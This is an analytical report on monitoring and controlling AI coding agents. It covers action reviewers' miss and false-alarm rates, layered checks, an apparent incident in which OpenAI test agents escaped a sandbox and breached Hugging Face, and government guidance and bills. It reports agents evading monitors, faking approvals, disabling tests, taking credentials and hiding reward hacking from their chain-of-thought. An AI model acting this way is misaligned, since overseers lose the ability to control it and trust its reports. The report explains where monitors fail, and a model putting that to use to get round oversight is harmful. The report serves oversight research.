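The second pass removes about 81,000 false alarms but lets through ten more harmful actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. In auto mode, a false alarm usually means the agent has to try once more, so the remaining 4,000 per million actions are tolerable. If a person spent half an hour investigating each alarm, the work would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year for one employee. That employee would find a real problem about once every 25 hours, and approval fatigue would soon return.

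Codex should produce fewer false alarms because most of its actions stay in the sandbox and never reach the reviewer. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 0.07% of all actions in ordinary use and caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. If every harmful action involved a request to leave the sandbox, the same calculation would give 90 caught and about 700 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real. The results for the two products are not directly comparable, though, because Anthropic measured its misses on real cases.

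Letting a blocked agent try again also adds risk, so a limit on retries matters for persistent agents. Suppose an agent responds to each block with a new version of the same harmful action, a reviewer misses each version 17% of the time, and the third block stops the agent. The chance that one version gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but in practice a reviewer that blocks one version will often block the next for the same reason.

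### Consent and coverage

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a destructive command but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a code submission, and the reviewer accepted that as permission to overwrite its history. A more capable reviewer will not necessarily solve this problem of implied limits, discussed in the first section, because the user's words may not settle what they agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

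An outside test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a pressure test of 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how sensitive the environment was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Because the test was designed to be hard, the 81% figure, like the blackmail rates, is not an estimate of everyday performance.

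Auto mode let through 115 overreaching actions. The separate rates for actions that reached the reviewer imply that it wrongly approved 64 of them. The other 51 were of kinds that Claude Code allows automatically, such as edits inside the project, so they never reached the reviewer and even a perfect one could not have caught them.

Anthropic has since improved the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mostly because Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. In auto mode, the reviewer is also designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the organisation, so it doesn't have to judge consent for them.

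Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving commands. They also don't regard it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them. For example, agents claimed approval that a reviewing agent had never given, or wrote in their reasoning that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it. A monitor that reads only actions might accept the disabled test as routine editing, but one that reads the reasoning would be much more likely to catch it. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read only actions and final answers did far worse than those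 that read the chain of thought.

### OpenAI's tests after the intrusion

The July tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion ran without OpenAI's action reviewer, its reasoning monitors or the instructions it gives models in its products. The company later tested what effect each would have had.

OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. Production instructions and software could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its level under the simpler instructions used for research models. That is a far larger reduction than the rules achieved in the blackmail experiment. But OpenAI does not give the baseline, so outsiders cannot tell how many violations would remain. If the measure carried over to the July attack, 1% of the roughly 700 agents that took part would be seven, and a single agent was enough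 to find and share the Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI also ran its action reviewer on recorded runs from the incident, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A recording can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They might have looked for another route, though repeated refusals would have stopped many runs. In normal use, the reviewer receives only actions that need extra permissions. The July agents got out through a package server that their sandbox allowed them to use, so some of their early steps might never have gone to review.

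According to OpenAI, the version of the reasoning monitor in use by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. To investigate the incident, however, the company had improved its monitoring of exactly the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it. If the deployed version included those improvements, the incident was an easy test for the monitor. An alert also would not have ended the attack by itself, since staff had let the same evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

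All three results come from OpenAI, the company that had the incident, which ran the tests knowing what had gone wrong. It calls the first two results preliminary. Together, the results are good evidence that the missing safeguards would have helped, but they provide little evidence of how well the safeguards would handle an incident that OpenAI has not yet seen.

OpenAI had a reason to switch off its production filters for dangerous requests. They would have flagged the work that ExploitGym requires, and the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. This is a much weaker reason to run without a monitor, because a monitor can observe a test without interfering with it.

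### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

During the events of 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had paged someone immediately, the rule would have required a pause within half an hour, about two hours before the agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets. But like any emergency stop, the rule comes too late to prevent a single destructive action like the one at PocketOS.

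The rule also works only if severe alerts are rare. If responders often pause important work because of false alarms, managers will be under pressure to raise the threshold. If pages arrive every few minutes, nobody can investigate them properly in the time allowed. OpenAI is working on software that automatically ends a test when nobody answers a page. It is also working on tools that halt every test of a given type at once, which large numbers of agents require.

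The rest of OpenAI's plan covers network isolation, training and clearer responsibility during incidents. Two separate sets of controls now restrict network access for high-risk work, so that if one fails, the other still applies. OpenAI requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one large training run restarted on 28 August after the company introduced stricter requirements. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

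### What each extra layer adds

OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security objective, which seems much safer than relying on one. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and fail independently, only 0.1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

But checks can all miss the same harmful actions. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful actions, and 5% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the checks can detect.

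| Number of checks | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | about 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 5.001% |

With the blind spot, three checks miss about 50 times as many harmful actions as the simple multiplication predicts, and adding a fourth barely helps. Finding a check that covers even part of the blind spot would help much more.

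Anthropic's experiment with the testers suggests that real checks overlap in this way. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those (13.6%), but they caught six. The commands that auto mode missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, so using both checks would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

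A test of prompt injection shows a similar gap. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to attack several coding agents. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with auto-review, so auto-review prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is useful, but OpenAI had reported that auto-review caught 99.3% of artificial injection attempts. The gap may be partly because attacks that fool the agent are also better than average at fooling auto-review. However, the two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

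Checks are more likely to fail independently if they work from different information. Anthropic's reviewer reads an agent's actions without its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning doesn't hide a forbidden action. A monitor that reads the reasoning may catch a bad plan whose individual steps look harmless. Two copies of the same model reading the same log would probably make many of the same mistakes. Sandboxes and narrow credentials don't depend on a model's judgement, which is a good reason to keep both even where the reviewer performs well.

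### How penalties can hide reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought works only if the agent writes down what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence that penalising a model during training for thoughts about cheating can backfire. The company analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which penalties affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

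Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

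A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Giving up the shortcut may also mean losing the reward it earns, so training can favour silence. Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and doesn't mention 112 of them. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, it would take about 1,260 by the end and leave about 459 unmentioned. A monitor could then miss about four times as many shortcuts as before, while anyone counting suspicious words would think the model was improving.

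Google's result comes from a single small run, but it fits earlier work. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward could produce better-behaved agents as long as the training pressure was low. Models learned to hide their intent under enough pressure, according to thezvi's summary of the paper in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The difference in pressure may explain why OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reached a more reassuring conclusion in May 2026. The company had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models to a limited extent, and found no clear evidence that they had become harder to monitor.

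A developer should generally keep the monitor's verdicts out of the training reward, even though the monitor may be the best available detector of bad behaviour and training could use its findings. It is safer to find out what let the agent take a shortcut, then fix the task or grade the finished work more carefully.

Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. eWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor the model through its reasoning. Cheng adds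 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had even stronger control, but nobody noticed at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was quoted by Transformer as saying that the ability to monitor reasoning has "no good substitute now". Action reviewers and sandboxes can stop particular steps, but they reveal little about why an agent chose them.

Less readable reasoning also makes a fall in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra wrote less down. OpenAI could separate these explanations by counting violations from the state in which each agent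 left its files and systems, as Wang and colleagues did in their replications.

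## What governments ask for and how incidents are counted

AI companies designed most of the checks described so far, and they decide what to publish about how well those checks work. In 2026, governments began to set out what they expect. In May, five countries published non-binding advice for organisations that build or use agents. In October, three US agencies published guidance, also non-binding, mainly for the companies that train and test agents.

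### The May advice: assume the unexpected

*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* comes from the cyber security agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May. ASD's ACSC (the Australian agency) and its partners describe five kinds of risk and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

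| Risk | Meaning | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure, for example because it checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker compromises a scheduling component and exploits a support agent's stored approvals |
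| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly or harmfully | An insider adds "clean up the firewall logs" to a routine request, and the agent deletes them |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | A planning fault overloads the system, and agents accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an outcome | Several agents together produce a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

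An attacker or a malicious insider causes the harm in the first three scenarios, and a malicious tool may make things worse in the fourth. Even the passage headed "Rogue agents" is about agents that an outsider has compromised. The agencies give less space to agents that go wrong by themselves. One example is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. Cyber security agencies naturally focus on attackers, but Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 harmful incidents.

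Much of the agencies' detailed advice is familiar, such as least privilege, short-lived credentials and several layers of checks. They also want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, and that agents have no permission to write to the logs. They say an agent that is uncertain should stop and pass the problem to a person.

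In their conclusion, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They give no calculation, but a simple one supports this advice. Suppose an agent saves €5 on each task and a mistake costs €200 to undo. The agent is then worth using if it makes a mistake less than once in 40 tasks, which about 120 tasks in a row without a mistake would establish with 95% confidence. If a mistake is irreversible and costs €500,000, the agent has to make one less than once in 100,000 tasks, which would take about 300,000 tasks without a mistake to establish. Few firms could run a trial that long, but many could make deletions reversible.

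The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their opening observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Followed literally, the advice would have kept agents away from the live databases at Replit and PocketOS, but it would also rule out much of the work that companies buy agents to do.

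### What counts as a control incident

In the summer before the October guidance, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). NIST, NSA and CISA call the systems covered by the guidance "super intelligence (SI) agents". "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI, so the guidance also covers AI that is no smarter than people.

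In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break a limit the operator had set or implied. The actions count even if they affect nobody outside the organisation and involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and carrying out financial transactions.

The agencies separately define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agent's failed attempt on 8 May to reach the internet through OpenAI's package server would probably qualify. A company that recorded near-misses would have had an entry about that server two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

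*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause, and listed reward hacking among the malfunctions in the second group. Its working definition of that group required harm. The October definition has no such requirement, so it covers an agent that breaks out of a sandbox without damaging anything.

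The agencies do not describe control incidents consistently, however. In its press release, NSA (2026) defines them as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". If an agent exceeded its permissions inside a closed test, that would be an incident under the guidance but perhaps not under the press release. The press release also refers to the user, while the guidance refers to the operator, who may be someone else. Two companies could therefore each follow an official definition and report different numbers of incidents.

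### The ten practices at an invented firm

In an invented example, an agent at a bathroom-fittings wholesaler with 300 employees matches suppliers' invoices to deliveries. One night it cannot find the delivery record for an invoice. It finds a former employee's saved login for the supplier's website, signs in and downloads the supplier's entire delivery file, which shows what other customers bought. It then matches the invoice and reports that the job is done.

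This is a control incident. Nobody told the agent to enter the supplier's system, and any reasonable reading of its task rules out using someone else's login to do so. If the website had refused the login because it had expired, the event would have been a near-miss. If the supplier's invoice had contained planted instructions to fetch the file, the agencies would not treat the agent's action as a control incident, because an adversary would have directed it, even though the supplier would have lost the same data.

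The agencies group their ten practices into five stages. The last column shows one way the wholesaler could apply each.

| Stage | Practice | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Restrict the agent to the invoice system and a short list of websites |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Decide who can stop the agent at night, and rehearse it |
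| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Raise an alert when a former employee's login is used |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Stage such a sign-in to see whether the alert works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save the agent's full record before anything overwrites it |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the agent and cancel the old login |
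| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Search for other stored logins before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell the supplier what the agent took and when |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Send the responsible agency an account of the incident |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish the lesson without the supplier's data |

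The first practice would have given most of the protection here, since an agent that cannot reach the supplier's website cannot sign in to it. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend instructions that state the limits of a task, which UK AISI had thought unnecessary in July. Other parts of the first practice reflect the summer's incidents more than a wholesaler's needs. The agencies want companies to use infrastructure once and then discard it where possible, and to restrict agents to intended channels of communication. Both measures would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to maintain a message board. The agencies also advise companies to take particular care with channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but the wholesaler doesn't have the weights.

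The wholesaler depends on its vendor for much of the rest. It can log the agent's actions, but the vendor may hold the reasoning behind them, and only the developer can retrain the model. NIST's bulletin on its May workshop report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. A firm that wants to follow the practices now should therefore settle by contract who keeps which records and for how long.

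Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks. Knowing the risks matters more than involving executives. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, the leaders of its response did not know about the agents' message board, and more senior people with the same information would probably have made the same decision.

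At the wholesaler, the detection practices are the most likely to fail, because the agent reported success and the invoice now matches. Without an alert on the old login, nobody has a reason to look, so the firm never responds, recovers or reports the incident.

### What the guidance offers victims

In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some force, because all ten practices are for the organisation that runs the agent to carry out. The supplier appears in practice 8 as somebody to contact, but it depends on the wholesaler to notice the incident and choose to get in touch.

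NIST, NSA and CISA treat an AI system as the source of a control incident and the outside system as the target of a cybersecurity incident, for which NIST already publishes general guidance. They also ask companies to create a channel for affected outsiders to report problems, but a victim can use it only if it knows which company to contact. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, it did not know whose model was responsible. A shared contact point that accepted evidence from victims who had not identified the developer would help more than a separate channel at every company. NIST's bulletin lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

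### The Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

Two days after OpenAI announced its involvement in the intrusion, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The power is meant for models that endanger human life or the economy.

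This standard depends on the developer's intention, so it would treat some cases differently from a test based on authorised scope. If a company built a model to take a dangerous action and the model took it against a customer's wishes, the developer would have intended an action the customer had not authorised. The harm threshold also excludes a deleted inbox or a lost booking database.

A shutdown order would probably have come too late to help Hugging Face. Most of the attack ended on 12 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI could already stop its tests, but it didn't understand what its agents were doing in them. For an order to arrive in time, a company would have to detect the problem and report it to the government within hours, so the reporting duty in such a law matters at least as much as the power to order a shutdown.

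Agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all reached real people or systems during structured tests. Researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and without an exemption they would have to report it constantly. But an exemption that still applied after an agent had reached people or systems outside the test would exclude the incidents that prompted the bill, so it would work better if it ended at the boundary of the test environment.

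The bill was still a proposal in October, when the legal scholar Kevin Frazier criticised kill-switch plans in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). He considers it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Deciding what to shut off is difficult. At PocketOS, revoking a single token would have stopped the agent, whereas switching off Claude Opus 4.6 would have interrupted service for all its other users. If thousands of test agents share an internal research model, halting that model might be the quickest remedy.

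The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, so it is further from becoming law than an introduced bill. Voluntary guidance gives victims no legal claim, but under the Act Hugging Face would have one against OpenAI, and the wholesaler's supplier might have one against the developer of the invoice agent.

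The MJ Rathbun case would be harder. Scott Shambaugh was a third party, but an anonymous operator had told the agent not to back down and had switched it between several companies' models. A court would have to establish which model wrote the post and whether the developer or the operator's instructions were to blame. PocketOS might not benefit at all because it was a customer, and whether it could recover its losses would depend more on its contracts.

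### Three counts of incidents

No one knows how common rogue behaviour is, which makes laws and guidance harder to judge. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found nearly 700 cases in posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026, and a fivefold rise over that period. METR has collected 44 incidents, and the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 since 2022.

The first count works out at more than 100 cases a month, and the Vienna database at fewer than one. Most of the gap must come from what each set of researchers counted and where they looked. Anyone can quickly post a screenshot of a disobedient agent, so a study of posts can pick up thousands of small annoyances that no company or newspaper would write up, as well as exaggerations and jokes. The Vienna database, with 30 entries in several years, can include only a small selection of cases.

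The unit of counting also differs. The intrusion at Hugging Face is one incident, but about 700 agents took part and ran code on 41 servers. UK AISI's July test could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Adding the three totals would therefore make no sense, even if nobody had counted the same event twice.

A fivefold rise in posts does not show that agents became five times as likely to misbehave. The number of cases that researchers find is roughly

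agent tasks × share that go wrong × share of those that users post × share of posts that researchers find

If people gave agents twice as many tasks by March and were two and a half times as likely to post about a failure, perhaps because such posts had become popular, reported cases would rise fivefold with no change in the agents. If usage had quadrupled instead, with the same increase in posting, the share of tasks that went wrong could have halved and reported cases would still have risen fivefold. The rise is still worth knowing about, because the number of people affected depends on the total number of failures, not the failure rate.

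All three totals probably leave out many incidents. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, although the company had the transcripts all along. Users also have no reason to post about an agent that exceeded its scope and reported success.

Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. If METR's list and the Vienna database covered the same kind of incident over the same period and had ten entries in common, the estimate would be 44 × 30 / 10 = 132 incidents. With 20 in common, it would be 66. The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than others to be on the second. Famous incidents tend to be on every list, which makes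 the estimate too low, and incidents that nobody has discovered cannot appear on either list.

### Why a total is not a rate

Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents attempted. Posts on X and lists of known incidents leave out the uneventful tasks. Developers have far better records of these tasks, but they have published those records only for particular tests and products.

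The choice of denominator can make the same behaviour look rare or common. Suppose an agent leaves its scope once in 1,000 tasks on average and handles 2,000 tasks a month. The rate per task is 0.1%, but about 86% of such agents would leave their scope at least once in a given month.

Among reports that give the total number of runs, incident rates depend heavily on the setting. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second, but UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may have given agents no way out of their environment. Neither rate predicts how an invoice agent would behave. Zhang found severe evasion in around 2% of 8,600 coding sessions, which is closer to everyday use, but that figure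 covers one type of behaviour in one sample of sessions.

A useful survey would take a random sample of ordinary tasks, apply one definition to all of them and record how often the agent had an opportunity to exceed its scope. Opportunities matter because an agent with no access to anything forbidden will have a perfect record. Researchers would need private transcripts, which users may reasonably not want to share. A developer could run the same classifier on its own logs and publish the counts, but outsiders would have to trust its choice of sample and definition.

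### The case for outside investigators

METR's work at OpenAI is the strongest practical argument for independent investigation. OpenAI had emphasised the agents' search for test solutions, whereas METR found that most were mainly focused on the grader. That difference affects the remedy, because making answers harder to steal does little to stop an agent that is trying to deceive the grader. A company can be sincere and still miss this difference, especially when its staff are explaining their own failure.

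NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies work with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, warned Congress in October that leading companies have come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone and ask companies to test their controls with people as well as AI systems. METR also had too much data for people to read and delegated most of its analysis to a model that had taken part in the attack, so an auditor that is independent of a company may still depend on that company's models.

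Critics reasonably ask why OpenAI and Anthropic turn to a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established incident-response firms. These firms have long experience of preserving evidence and tracing intruders, which would be useful when agents have falsified their own records. But they are less likely to know how training rewards shape an agent's behaviour, or how to test whether its written reasoning can be trusted. An investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion needed both kinds of expertise.

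The greater weakness is that METR worked by invitation, within limits that OpenAI had set or agreed to. An investigator with legal authority could choose its own questions without worrying about being invited back. Companies might then become more guarded about what their staff write down, so the investigator would also need the power to make them preserve records. For incidents like this one, those records should include the model itself, which METR could not question because OpenAI had deactivated it.
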